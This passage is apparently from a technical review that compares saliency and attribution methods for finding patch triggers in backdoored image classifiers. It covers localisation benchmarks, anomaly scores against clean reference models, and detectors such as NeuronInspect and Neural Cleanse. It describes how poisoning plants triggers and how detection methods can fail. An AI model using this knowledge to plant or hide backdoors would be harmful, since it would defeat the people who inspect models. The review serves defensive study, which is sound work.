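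LIME did less well on IOU, with the second-lowest average of the seven methods on the models with eight targets. It did worst on triggers that differed in shape, with an IOU between 0.13 and 0.18, although its recovering rate was at least 97% on four of those six models. A box that contains the whole trigger and has an IOU of 0.18 is more than five times the trigger's area. LIME's low recovering differences mean that few trigger pixels were left outside its boxes, which suggests that its IOU was low because the boxes were too large.

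Grad-CAM's maps were coarse, as expected, and they failed in opposite ways on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. On ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel square in the corner, its IOU was 0.16 and its recovering rate was 100%. The boxes covered the trigger but were far too large, perhaps 50 pixels wide. On VGG-16 with a 40-pixel square in the corner, the IOU was almost the same (0.17), but the recovering rate was only 13%. Grad-CAM marked a small region inside the trigger, and repairing that region usually wasn't enough to change the prediction. Both maps might still be good enough for an inspector who only wants to know where to look.

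Some of these averages are based on very few photos. For triggers of different shapes in random positions, every recovering rate is a multiple of 25% on VGG-16 and of one seventh on ResNet-50. This suggests that as few as four photos passed the selection for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-50, so differences between methods on those two models mean little.

### Trigger size and placement

Larger triggers were generally harder to remove. These are the average recovering rates on the single-target models, with six models for each size:

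| Method | 20 pixels | 40 pixels | 60 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradients | 75% | 73% | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 80% | 71% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 67% | 64% | 47% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 76% | 75% | 70% |
| Occlusion | 82% | 45% | 48% |
| Feature ablation | 80% | 72% | 61% |
| LIME | 94% | 84% | 67% |

LIME's lead is large for the smallest squares and absent for the largest, probably because the classifiers did not need the whole patch. Lin and colleagues show examples in which the repair removes most of the trigger but the remaining pixels still cause the error. The larger the patch, the more likely a slightly inaccurate box is to leave enough of it behind to cause the error. On VGG-16, plain gradients marked only the edges of the larger squares, and with a 60-pixel square in the corner, repairing the marked area corrected just 24% of the images.

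Trigger placement affected the two families of methods differently. When the trigger moved from the corner to random positions, the average IOU on the single-target models fell from 0.46 to 0.29 for occlusion, from 0.46 to 0.34 for feature ablation and from 0.47 to 0.39 for LIME. It rose from 0.43 to 0.56 for guided backpropagation, and plain gradients and guided Grad-CAM also improved.

Lin and colleagues attribute the worse results for occlusion and feature ablation to these methods' fixed steps and groups, which may fit a patch in the corner but cut through one elsewhere. That seems plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because LIME has no fixed grid and also got worse. Lin and colleagues used each method's default settings and note that other settings might do better. The size of the sliding square could make a big difference for occlusion in particular.

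The perturbation methods were much slower than the gradient methods, which need only one backward pass through the network. Feature ablation was the slowest, taking more than 75 seconds per map on VGG-16. That is fast enough for inspecting one suspicious photo, but probably too slow for a system that checks every incoming image.

### Can the methods beat an edge detector?

Casper and colleagues applied 16 methods from Captum, a library of explanation methods, to a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same planted patches. Ten of the methods use gradients and six use perturbations. They made maps of 100 photos, each with a 64-pixel patch, and computed the correlation across pixels between each map and the true mask, which is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. A perfect map scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0.

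They also scored an ordinary edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a photo without using the classifier. Its output is therefore the same whether the classifier is clean or poisoned, and whether the class being explained is "harvester" or "tench". It should still score above zero, because a pasted patch usually adds some edges. A saliency method that scores no better than the edge detector has told the inspector no more about the classifier than a drawing of the photo would.

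The edge-detector baseline would be unfair if the patches had sharp borders, which it could easily detect. Casper and colleagues blurred the patches' borders when they poisoned the training images, so that the networks could not learn to detect sharp edges instead of the picture on the patch. If the test patches had the same soft borders, the edge detector had to rely mostly on edges inside the patch, such as the points of a star. It would also have highlighted background edges, such as those of twigs and bricks, so it was not a hard baseline to beat.

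Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients and four perturbation methods (feature ablation, LIME, feature permutation and Shapley value sampling) did slightly better than it on average. The other ten methods, including guided backpropagation, guided Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, did not. Counting occlusion, five of the six perturbation methods beat the edge detector on average, compared with one of the ten gradient methods.

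These results are poor, given that the photos contained the trigger and it was large and easy to see. Casper and colleagues add that occlusion has known problems with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that work together, so its success with these patches may not extend to other triggers.

The correlation can be low even when a map shows where the trigger is. A map that marks exactly one quarter of the patch and nothing else scores only 0.48, and a map with a single bright pixel in the middle of the patch scores about 0.02. Beating the edge detector therefore shows that a method is informative, but a method that fails to beat it may still help a person find the trigger.

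### Why the two tests disagree

The results conflict most for large patches in random positions on ResNet-50, which both studies tested. Lin and colleagues used 60-pixel squares and measured a recovering rate of 15% for occlusion and 87% for guided Grad-CAM. Casper and colleagues used 64-pixel patches and found that occlusion was the best method, while guided Grad-CAM did no better than an edge detector.

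The scoring is probably part of the explanation. Suppose a map marks only a two-pixel-wide outline of a 64-pixel patch. The smallest rectangle around that outline fits the patch perfectly, so its IOU is 1, but the map's correlation with the true mask is only 0.34 because most of the patch is left blank. Scoring by box therefore favours methods with thin, sharp maps, such as guided Grad-CAM, while correlation favours methods that fill in the area, such as occlusion. Smooth maps also have few edges from which to draw a box.

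The triggers also differed. A plain grey square looks the same throughout, so any piece of it may be enough to set off the planted behaviour, in which case covering part of it with occlusion's small sliding square would have little effect. A smiley or a clownfish has distinct parts that the network may need to see together. The window settings for occlusion may have differed too. With so many differences, it is hard to say which mattered most.

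Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, raise a more basic objection to the test by Lin and colleagues, which is that the trigger alone may not have caused the wrong answer. If the hay in the harvester photo also looks a little like a tench, a map that marks some of the hay is partly right. The objection is fair in principle, but when a trigger works on 99% of photos, the rest of the photo usually can't matter much.

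Yang and colleagues' own test avoids the problem of oversized boxes by replacing the k% of pixels with the highest scores, so every method repairs the same number of pixels. They applied nine methods to poisoned ResNet-18 networks whose trigger was a half-transparent watermark. Gradient methods and those related to integrated gradients generally did better than Grad-CAM and its relatives. More visible triggers were not easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network learns an obvious trigger so easily that its weights need little fine adjustment, but they did not test this explanation.

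Yang and colleagues left out occlusion, LIME and similar methods, saying they are unreliable and need a lot of computation. They recommend "perturbation-based" methods to defenders, but seem to mean gradient methods that average over altered copies of the image, such as SmoothGrad. Their results therefore can't settle the dispute about occlusion and aren't direct evidence about RISE.

### Planted features other than triggers

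Two further studies used features that resemble triggers. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photos of pairs of similar bird species and assigned the two species labels at random. They then altered every photo with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark or blurring a region, and trained classifiers to predict the labels. Only the alteration predicted the label, so an accurate classifier had to rely on it, which deals with the objection about the hay.

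About 70 of the 100 models reached an accuracy above 95%. For these models, nearly all of a map's total score should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five methods (plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) did this consistently. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, did best. On average, the altered regions covered 40% of the image, and 69% of SHAP's score fell inside them, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

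*Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tested saliency methods on 608 images in which an attacker had changed the pixels of one region to fool a classifier. LIME located the altered region better than plain gradients and guided backpropagation did. The test may have favoured LIME, because the altered regions were segments of the image and LIME also works with segments. Still, the result agrees with LIME's good recovering rates on small triggers.

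### Does RISE's ranking carry over to triggers?

RISE scored best on insertion and deletion in 2018, but newer methods have since overtaken it on ordinary images. In addition to the comparisons above, *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) reports an ImageNet insertion score of 0.806 for RISE, behind LIME (0.823), Grad-CAM (0.861) and ReX (0.879). On deletion, where lower is better, RISE scored 0.514, the worst of the eight methods. Its results on ordinary images therefore give little reason to expect it to outperform other methods at finding triggers.

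Rankings of saliency methods also transfer badly from one network to another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by the pointing game on eight networks, using the same photos each time. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. If changing the network can reorder the methods, changing the target from ordinary objects to triggers could easily do so too.

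LIME offers a better guide, because the two methods are closely related mathematically. Suppose that both hide the same regions, each with probability ½, and that LIME gives every altered copy equal weight. With enough copies, LIME's coefficient for region j is

β_j = E[f | j visible] − E[f | j hidden]

RISE's score is the first of these two averages. The overall average E[f] lies halfway between them, so

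S_j = E[f] + β_j / 2

The LIME and RISE maps would then rank the regions identically. In practice, the methods differ mainly in the shape of their regions. LIME's regions follow the colours in the photo, while RISE uses soft-edged squares in random positions.

We can only infer from this how RISE might do on triggers. Like LIME, it should be good at including a small patch in the marked area. It should be worse than LIME at outlining a patch of a single colour, because it has no segment that fits the patch. Placing the patch at random might hurt RISE less than it hurt occlusion and feature ablation, because RISE shifts its grid with every mask and so doesn't depend on how the patch lines up with the grid.

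In the worked example with the yellow square, RISE struggled both when the classifier needed every trigger cell and when any one of several was enough. In Lin and colleagues' results, part of a trigger was often enough, so their models may lie between these extremes, where RISE should work better. Suppose the probability of "tench" rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in proportion to the share of the trigger that is visible. The gap between trigger cells and background cells is then 0.4/k for a trigger of k cells, which is 0.10 for four cells and 0.044 for nine. Even the smaller gap is about seven times the sampling noise with 8,000 masks.

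Occlusion's success in Casper and colleagues' test is weaker evidence for RISE than the broader pattern, in which five of six perturbation methods beat the edge detector on average. Unlike RISE, occlusion covers only one spot at a time, so the classifier sees a nearly normal image. RISE's wide blobs would not lower its score too much, because a uniform blob 96 pixels wide around a 64-pixel patch still has a correlation of 0.63 with the true mask.

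There seems to be no published test that compares RISE with other methods at locating a trigger in a poisoned classifier. The nearest thing is an experiment by Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, with clean classifiers. They pasted part of a photo of a red panda into other photos and kept 1,000 composites that two networks both classified as "red panda". They then checked how well each method's top-ranked pixels overlapped with the pasted piece:

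| Share of photos with | RISE | DeepCover | Extremal | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOU of at least 0.5 | 55.8% | 76.7% | 70.7% | 0% |
| IOU of at least 0.6 | 42.9% | 54.9% | 21.5% | 0% |
| IOU of at least 0.7 | 25.7% | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0% |

The people who ran this test also developed DeepCover. Like RISE, it hides random pixels, but it counts how often the classifier's answer stays the same and uses the masks that hide a pixel as well as those that show it. Extremal searches for the region of a given size that best preserves the answer. RISE found the panda less often than either method but had the largest number of close matches, so its maps can be more precise than their blurry look suggests. Grad-CAM's score of exactly zero is hard to believe, because its average IOU reached 0.74 on one of the poisoned models. The zero may come from how the test used Grad-CAM.

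Like a patch trigger, a pasted panda takes up a small part of the photo and determines the answer. But the networks learned to recognise pandas from thousands of varied photos, whereas a trigger looks much the same every time. Sun, Chockler and colleagues also tested a poisoned face recogniser with a square trigger in the lower right corner. The 8% of pixels that DeepCover ranked highest matched the trigger with an IOU of at least 0.5 in 80% of cases. They report no scores for RISE or the other methods on this test.

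*Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) points out that RISE can highlight evidence that is not specific to the class it is explaining, and proposes a variant that contrasts that class with the others. This flaw probably matters less for triggers than for ordinary objects, because a trigger is highly specific to its target class. Standard RISE should therefore usually be good enough for finding triggers.

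RISE would probably lead an inspector to the right part of the image for most small and medium-sized patches, and more reliably than guided backpropagation or integrated gradients. It is less likely to beat LIME or a well-tuned occlusion window. The red panda test is the only direct evidence for this. Running RISE on the 36 models of Lin and colleagues, whose code is public, would provide much better evidence.

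## Whether maps of ordinary images differ between poisoned and clean models

Saliency maps of ordinary images can't mark the trigger, but a poisoned classifier's maps might differ in some general way from a clean classifier's, which would help with model-level detection. In the main test of this idea, each saliency method detected between one and four of six poisoned models, and the comparison required a dozen clean models. Two studies of planted cues that resemble triggers reached opposite conclusions, largely because one measured how similar the maps looked and the other trained a classifier to tell them apart.

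### How poisoning could change the maps

Without the trigger, the planted behaviour stays inactive, so any difference in the maps has to come from side effects of the poisoning on the rest of the network. An experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* shows how little a map can reveal in this situation. The researchers added a red square to training photos of sheep and trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network came to rely on the square and often classified sheep without it as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, even though the missing square caused the error. The researchers found the square by tracing the error back to the most influential training images, which an inspector with only a model file doesn't have.

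Poisoning could plausibly affect how the network handles ordinary images, because it uses the same weights for ordinary and triggered ones. Some of its filters have to respond to the yellow square, and its "tench" output has to be high both for real tench and for photos of other things stamped with the square. Maps of real tench are therefore probably the most likely to change. A similar side effect may explain why the traffic-sign detector with the bomb trigger lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on speed-limit signs, its target class.

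Comparing maps is difficult because they also change when the same network is trained again. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained the same design twice on chest X-rays and compared the two networks' maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and about 0 for unrelated ones. SmoothGrad maps averaged 0.18 on one dataset and 0.27 on the other, while XRAI, which scores whole segments of the image, reached 0.64 and 0.84. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found similarly low agreement on eye scans. When two copies of VGG19 or InceptionV3 had learned from different parts of the data, the median correlation between their maps was generally between 0 and 0.25.

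Poisoning therefore has to change the maps by more than retraining does, or in a more consistent way. Smoothing the maps might help. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, proved that averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image, as SmoothGrad does, tightens the bound on how much a map can depend on the training data. But the smoothed map can drift further from the original as the noise increases, which could erase faint traces of poisoning. The benefit isn't guaranteed either, since SmoothGrad was the least repeatable of the eight methods that Arun and colleagues tried.

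### Comparing a suspect with twelve clean models

In the most direct test, Denain and Steinhardt compared 12 reference models, all ResNet-50 networks, with 24 unusual models of seven types, six of which were poisoned. The others included models trained on noisy images, models trained without any photos of one class, and a model trained on photos with blurred faces.

For each model, they made maps of 50 randomly chosen ImageNet photos, always explaining the class that the model itself predicted. The *anomaly score* of a suspect's map z is

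A = [ (1/n) · Σ_i d(z, z_i) ] / [ (2/(n(n−1))) · Σ_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j) ]

Here z_1 to z_n are the reference models' maps of the same photo, with n = 12, and d is the distance between two maps. The numerator is the suspect's average distance from the reference maps, and the denominator is the average distance between the reference maps. If the clean reference maps are 0.40 apart on average and the suspect's map is on average 0.44 from them, its score is 0.44/0.40 = 1.1. Dividing accounts for the variation that comes from retraining.

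The distance d is LPIPS, which runs two pictures through an image network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. Denain and Steinhardt chose it because it agrees well with people's judgements of similarity. They averaged the anomaly score over the 50 photos and counted a suspect model as detected if its average was higher than every reference model's.

This rule will produce some false alarms. If a thirteenth clean model is no different from the other twelve, it has a 1 in 13 chance (about 8%) of having the highest score. The rate would be higher if the researchers applied the formula to the reference models exactly as written, because including each model's zero distance from itself would lower its score by a twelfth. They probably didn't, because with the main version of LPIPS, no method flagged any of the three models with a missing class or the model with blurred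 faces, and all four should be close to normal.

The researchers repeated the test with three versions of LPIPS, each based on a different network. The table shows how many of the six poisoned models were detected, with the share in brackets for the main version.

| Method | AlexNet (main version) | VGG | SqueezeNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 (0.67) | 1 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 (0.50) | 3 | 3 |
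| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 (0.50) | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 (0.17) | 2 | 1 |
| Caricatures | 6 (1.00) | 5 | 6 |

The overall pattern across the 24 models is robust to the choice of distance, as Denain and Steinhardt say, but the count for guided backpropagation on the poisoned models ranges from one to five depending on the distance. Only Grad-CAM gave the same count with every distance, and it missed half of the poisoned models each time. Six poisoned models are too few to justify ranking the saliency methods.

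The poisoning was also heavier than an attacker would need. For three of the six models, the researchers put the trigger on 30% to 50% of the training images, whereas Casper and colleagues planted working patches by poisoning one image in 3,000. The three models Grad-CAM detected may have been these same three, in which case it missed all the more lightly poisoned ones. The published results give only the share of models detected, so they don't show which ones were.

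However, the choice of photos may have made the task harder than necessary. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a random set of 50 photos has only about a 5% chance of including any from the target class. If the side effects are concentrated in that class, most of the photos tested were unlikely to show them. An inspector who doesn't know the target class could try photos of every class, but this would take at least 20 times as many photos.

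### What caricatures add

Caricatures did best by a wide margin, but they aren't saliency maps. A caricature is an artificial picture that exaggerates what one layer of the network responds to in a photo:

caricature_ℓ(x) = argmax over x' of ⟨f_ℓ(x'), f_ℓ(x)⟩

The vector f_ℓ(x) holds the activations of layer ℓ for photo x, and ⟨·,·⟩ is the dot product. An optimiser builds a new picture x', the caricature, from scratch to activate the layer in the same pattern as the photo, but more strongly. If a layer responds to fur in a photo of a dog, the caricature might be covered in fur, but it doesn't show where the fur was in the photo.

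Denain and Steinhardt made caricatures for seven layers and averaged the scores. With the main version of LPIPS, no single layer detected all six poisoned models. The best two layers detected five each, and two others detected none. The averaged scores detected all six, perhaps because averaging cancelled out some of the random variation between models.

Poisoning therefore left traces in how these networks processed ordinary images. The saliency maps probably missed many of them because a map shows only what matters for one output, whereas a caricature reflects a layer's whole pattern of activation. However, caricatures take a lot of computation. With 512 optimisation steps per picture, 50 photos, seven layers and 13 models require about 2.3 million steps. Caricatures also need full access to the weights, which RISE does not need.

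Denain and Steinhardt didn't test RISE or any other perturbation method. RISE's random masks would add another source of variation, since Brunke and colleagues found that its maps of the same photo from the same model often disagreed. Using the same masks for the suspect model and every reference model should remove part of this noise. Whether RISE would then do better than Grad-CAM is unknown.

### Singling out triggered images

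The same four saliency methods did far better when the images contained the trigger. In their localisation test, Denain and Steinhardt computed anomaly scores for 40 ordinary photos and 40 triggered ones. A useful method should score the triggered images higher.

They measured this with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of triggered images that an inspector catches against the share of ordinary images flagged by mistake, as the threshold for flagging varies. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 100% means perfect separation and 50% is chance. With 40 images of each kind there are 1,600 pairs, and an AUROC of 94% means the triggered image scored higher in about 1,504 of them. In a sample of this size, values between 40% and 60% cannot be told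 apart from chance.

| Method | AUROC on the six poisoned models |
| --- | --- |
| Guided backpropagation | 100% on all six |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 96% to 100% |
| Grad-CAM | 95% to 99% |
| Integrated gradients | 94% to 99% |
| Caricatures, by layer | 37% to 93% |

The contrast with the detection test arises mainly because the trigger changes the suspect's prediction. For a harvester photo with the yellow square, the reference models' maps explain "harvester" and the suspect's map explains "tench", so the maps differ in both the class they explain and the evidence for it. For an ordinary photo, all 13 models usually predict the same class from much the same evidence.

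The saliency methods did much worse with planted cues that may not have changed the model's answer. Four of the unusual models had learned from photos with the number of the correct class printed in the corner. When the researchers added a number to test photos, the methods' AUROC ranged from 42% to 85%. If they printed the correct number, the suspect and reference models would mostly have agreed on the class, which would explain why their maps were harder to tell apart.

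This test is much easier to pass than matching the outline of the patch. The suspect's map only has to differ from the reference maps, so it could highlight the hay, miss the yellow square and still get a high score. That helps explain how guided backpropagation could reach 100% here when it couldn't beat an edge detector in the test by Casper and colleagues. An inspector could use these scores to learn which images to worry about, but not necessarily where to look in them.

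The maps are also probably unnecessary for this task. The poisoned models were wrong on nearly all triggered images, so an inspector with 12 clean models could flag every image on which the suspect model disagrees with all of them. This baseline would take much less computation than the maps, so the maps should have to outperform it. Denain and Steinhardt don't report how well it would work.

A detector with a high AUROC can also raise too many false alarms. Even if all 40 triggered images score higher than all 40 ordinary ones, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7%. At that rate, a classifier that receives a million ordinary images and ten triggered ones would produce 70,000 false alarms.

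### Planted cues in X-rays and dog photos

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared maps from clean models with maps from models that relied on a planted cue, which was a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. The classifiers predicted age group from hand X-rays, arthritis severity from knee X-rays, or dog breed.

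Such a cue has a lot in common with a trigger. Adebayo and colleagues measured each model's reliance on it with a *spurious score*:

P( f(x with the cue) = c | f(x) ≠ c )

The score is the share of images that switch to class c when someone adds the cue, which is nearly the same as the attack success rate. A model counted as reliant on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

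Adebayo and colleagues added the cue to training images that already belonged to class c, whereas a typical trigger attack relabels images from other classes. Their setup is closer to the poisoning attacks that keep every label correct. The network can then neglect the real features of class c, as in the experiment with sheep and cows, so the side effects on ordinary images of that class may well be larger than with a typical trigger. If maps can't reveal a cue of this kind, they will probably be poor at revealing triggers too.

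The researchers used two measures that matter here, both based on SSIM. The *cause-for-concern measure* compares the cue-reliant model's maps with the clean model's maps on images without the cue. A high value is bad news for the inspector, because the maps of the faulty model look normal. The *false-alarm measure* makes the same comparison on images with the cue. A high value means that the clean model's maps look like those of the faulty one, so the inspector might accuse a clean model. These are the results for the hospital tag:

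| Method | Concern: hands | Concern: knees | Concern: dogs | False alarm: hands | False alarm: knees | False alarm: dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradients | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

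With the blurred background, the cause-for-concern values ranged from 0.22 to 0.38 for the first three methods and from 0.64 to 0.71 for guided backpropagation.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't alert an inspector who has only images without the cue. But as a rule of thumb, they count an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, and most of the values for the first three methods fall in that range. The faulty model's maps therefore looked quite different from the clean model's, which on the face of it should have alerted the inspector.

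Adebayo and colleagues didn't report the SSIM between two clean models, though they trained five models of each kind and could have calculated it. The 0.18 and 0.27 that Arun and colleagues measured for SmoothGrad are even lower than the 0.33 to 0.41 in the table. The X-rays and networks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that retraining alone can easily produce differences of this size. Adebayo and colleagues were therefore probably right that the maps give no clear warning, but their published figures don't establish it.

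The false-alarm results are more convincing. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the clean models' maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, and found similarities of 0.41 to 0.81. The clean models barely responded to the tag, yet their maps still tended to highlight it. This fits the earlier finding that many gradient methods do no better than an edge detector. A highlighted sticker is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless the classifier's answer is also wrong.

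### Trouble with the similarity score

SSIM is an awkward tool for this job. For each small patch of two maps A and B, it is

SSIM = (2·μ_A·μ_B + c_1)(2·σ_AB + c_2) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + c_1)(σ_A² + σ_B² + c_2))

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance, σ_AB the covariance, and c_1 and c_2 are small constants. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that its expected absolute value is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated. A method whose maps are mostly noise will thus get a low score between any two models, as if it were very sensitive to the difference between them.

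There is also no agreed threshold for calling two maps similar. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) requires an SSIM of at least 0.99, based on how people rate the similarity of pictures. Adebayo and colleagues call anything above 0.75 highly similar. With the stricter threshold, every value in the table would count as a difference.

### Training a classifier to read the maps

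In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply directly to Adebayo and colleagues. They argue that researchers should ask whether the maps contain any information about the planted cue, visible or not. They train a second classifier to predict from a single map whether it came from a cue-reliant model or a clean one.

For each cue, they trained 100 models of each kind. Maps from 70 cue-reliant and 70 clean models served as training data for the second classifier, and maps of new images from the remaining 30 and 30 served as the test. The *explainer divergence score* is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means that it found nothing useful. In theory, the lowest possible loss of such a classifier is

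loss = 1 − D_JS

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure in bits of how far apart the two sets of maps are. The real classifiers were rarely good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy instead.

The first test of the competing measures used two sets of artificial maps. In the ideal set, the cue-reliant model's maps marked the cue, or the place where it would have been, whenever that was relevant. In the other set, the maps were pure noise. The divergence score clearly separated the two, at 82% for the ideal maps and 51% for the noise. The cause-for-concern measure hardly distinguished them, at 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise.

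The value for noise is odd, because Adebayo and colleagues measured an SSIM below 0.001 between pictures of random noise. The scale of the maps probably explains the difference. If the maps' values are small compared with the constants c_1 and c_2, the constants dominate the formula and push the result towards 1. That would make SSIM values from different studies even harder to compare.

The main test used integrated gradients and two collections of simple computer-drawn shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cue was a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. The table gives the second classifier's accuracy on maps of images *without* the cue, as when an inspector has only ordinary images. "Cue class" means the class whose training images contained the cue.

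| Cue | dSprites, cue class | dSprites, other classes | 3dshapes, cue class | 3dshapes, other classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Square | 84% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 90% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Noise | 86% | 61% | 100% | 98% |

On 3dshapes, a single map of an image without the cue was nearly always enough to tell a poisoned model from a clean one, even if the image belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues report that these maps showed nothing obvious that a person could have used. On dSprites, the signal was much stronger in the cue class, which supports inspecting images of the target class.

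Even the lower figures could be useful, because an inspector can make many maps of the same model. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 51 maps would raise an accuracy of 59% to about 90%. But maps from one model probably share many errors, so the gain would be smaller.

Cardozo and colleagues show that maps of ordinary images can contain traces of a planted cue, at least when the images are simple. They don't really address the practical problem that an inspector doesn't know the cue, because they trained their classifier on 70 models with the same cue that it later had to detect. A fairer test would be to train it on models with squares and test it on models with stripes. They also chose the strength of each cue to make the models rely on it as much as possible, whereas a careful attacker would try to disturb the network as little as possible. Their images were shapes on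 plain backgrounds, which are very different from ImageNet photos, where maps from different clean models vary more. It is also unclear whether automatic detectors trained on features of saliency maps work on triggers that they haven't seen.

### The need for comparable clean models

All of these tests require other models. Denain and Steinhardt used 12 clean models, each trained for 90 passes through ImageNet. Cardozo and colleagues used 140 models to train the second classifier for each cue. Adebayo and colleagues needed only clean models of the same design, but their results are hard to interpret without comparing several clean models with each other.

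*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent method that is less noisy because it pools maps over a whole dataset. The method divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by importance and takes the median rank of each. It then measures how closely the suspect model's ranking matches that of a second model trained to detect the suspected cue, after removing what both share with a third model trained on balanced data. For a hair-colour classifier that had learned to use gender as a shortcut, this partial correlation was 0.96, and it fell as the training data became more balanced. But the inspector has to name the suspected cue and have images labelled for it, which for a trigger would require already knowing what the trigger was. The method also assumes that the images are roughly aligned, as portraits and brain scans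 are.

Many inspectors won't have trusted clean models for comparison. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a study of poisoned language models, describes a realistic defender as someone with a private set of clean test data but no trusted clean model. Such a defender could download other image classifiers to compare, but one of them might be poisoned too, and they would differ from the suspect model in more than their random starting point. When Arun and colleagues compared networks of two different designs on pneumonia X-rays, every method's maps agreed less than they did between two networks of the same design. The more the clean models' maps differ from each other, the more unusual a poisoned model's maps have to be to stand out.

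Denain and Steinhardt made their reference models as alike as possible to keep the test easy, and they point out that passing an easy test proves little. They also note that a new model may differ from older ones in ways that don't matter. In their experiment, every method detected at least five of the six models given adversarial training, a standard way of making a classifier harder to fool. An inspector who finds unusual maps would still have to work out whether someone had poisoned the model or just trained it differently.

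## Automatic detectors built on saliency maps

Software can compare the saliency maps for every class and test whether a highlighted region controls the classifier's answer, which is impractical for a person looking at heatmaps. Detectors built on saliency maps have caught or disabled most patch triggers when given a triggered image. When they had only ordinary images, they worked well in small tests, but on larger and more varied collections they fell behind methods that reconstruct the trigger.

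### Why ordinary images can be enough

RISE can't reveal a trigger that is missing from the image, because it only hides what is already there. A gradient measures how an output would change if a pixel changed, whatever the pixel shows now. If a classifier has learned to label images with a yellow square in the bottom right corner as "tench", making that corner slightly yellower may raise the "tench" output a little, even in a photo without the square. The gradient map for "tench" could then highlight that corner.

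The inspector doesn't know that the target class is "tench", but software can make a saliency map for every class and look for one that stands out. Because this method compares the classifier's classes with each other, it doesn't need the clean reference models that Denain and Steinhardt's anomaly scores required.

### Comparing the maps of all classes

*NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) turned this idea into a detector that needs the classifier's weights and a few ordinary images. The detector computes the gradient of each class's raw output, before the network converts outputs into probabilities. A class's probability can rise just because the other outputs fall, which would make the map misleading. Like guided backpropagation, the detector keeps only positive signals as it works backward through the network.

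The detector then describes each class's maps with three numbers:

sparseness = Σ |M_ij|

smoothness = Σ |(∇²M)_ij|

persistence = number of pixels where T(M_1) ⊕ T(M_2) ⊕ … ⊕ T(M_k) = 1

M is a map, and ∇² measures how sharply each pixel's score differs from its neighbours' scores. T sets every pixel to 1 or 0 depending on whether its score passes a threshold, and ⊕ is "exclusive or". Despite the names, low values are suspicious. They mean the map highlights little, has few abrupt changes, and looks much the same for different photos. With two photos, the persistence score counts the pixels that one map highlights and the other doesn't. With more photos, it counts the pixels that an odd number of maps highlight. The printed formula therefore suits only an even number of photos, since with three identical maps it would count every highlighted pixel instead of none.

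A weighted sum of the three numbers gives each class c a score s_c, and the detector computes an anomaly index:

A_c = (median of all class scores − s_c) / MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a class score from the median. If the median is 100, the MAD is 10 and "tench" scores 65, its index is 3.5. The detector flags any class with an index above 2 as a likely target.

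Huang and colleagues tested four poisoned digit classifiers and 20 poisoned classifiers of German traffic signs, with triggers on 1% of the training images. The detector flagged and identified the correct target class in all 24, with anomaly indices from 3.04 to 6.67. The highest index for any class was 1.77 in a clean digit classifier and 1.34 in a clean sign classifier.

They compared the detector with Neural Cleanse, which searches for the smallest patch that makes a model assign images to each class and flags classes with unusually small patches. Neural Cleanse flagged only the right class for 11 of the 20 sign classifiers. It missed all four models with the largest patches. It was also about ten times slower, taking 557 seconds per sign classifier against the detector's 54.

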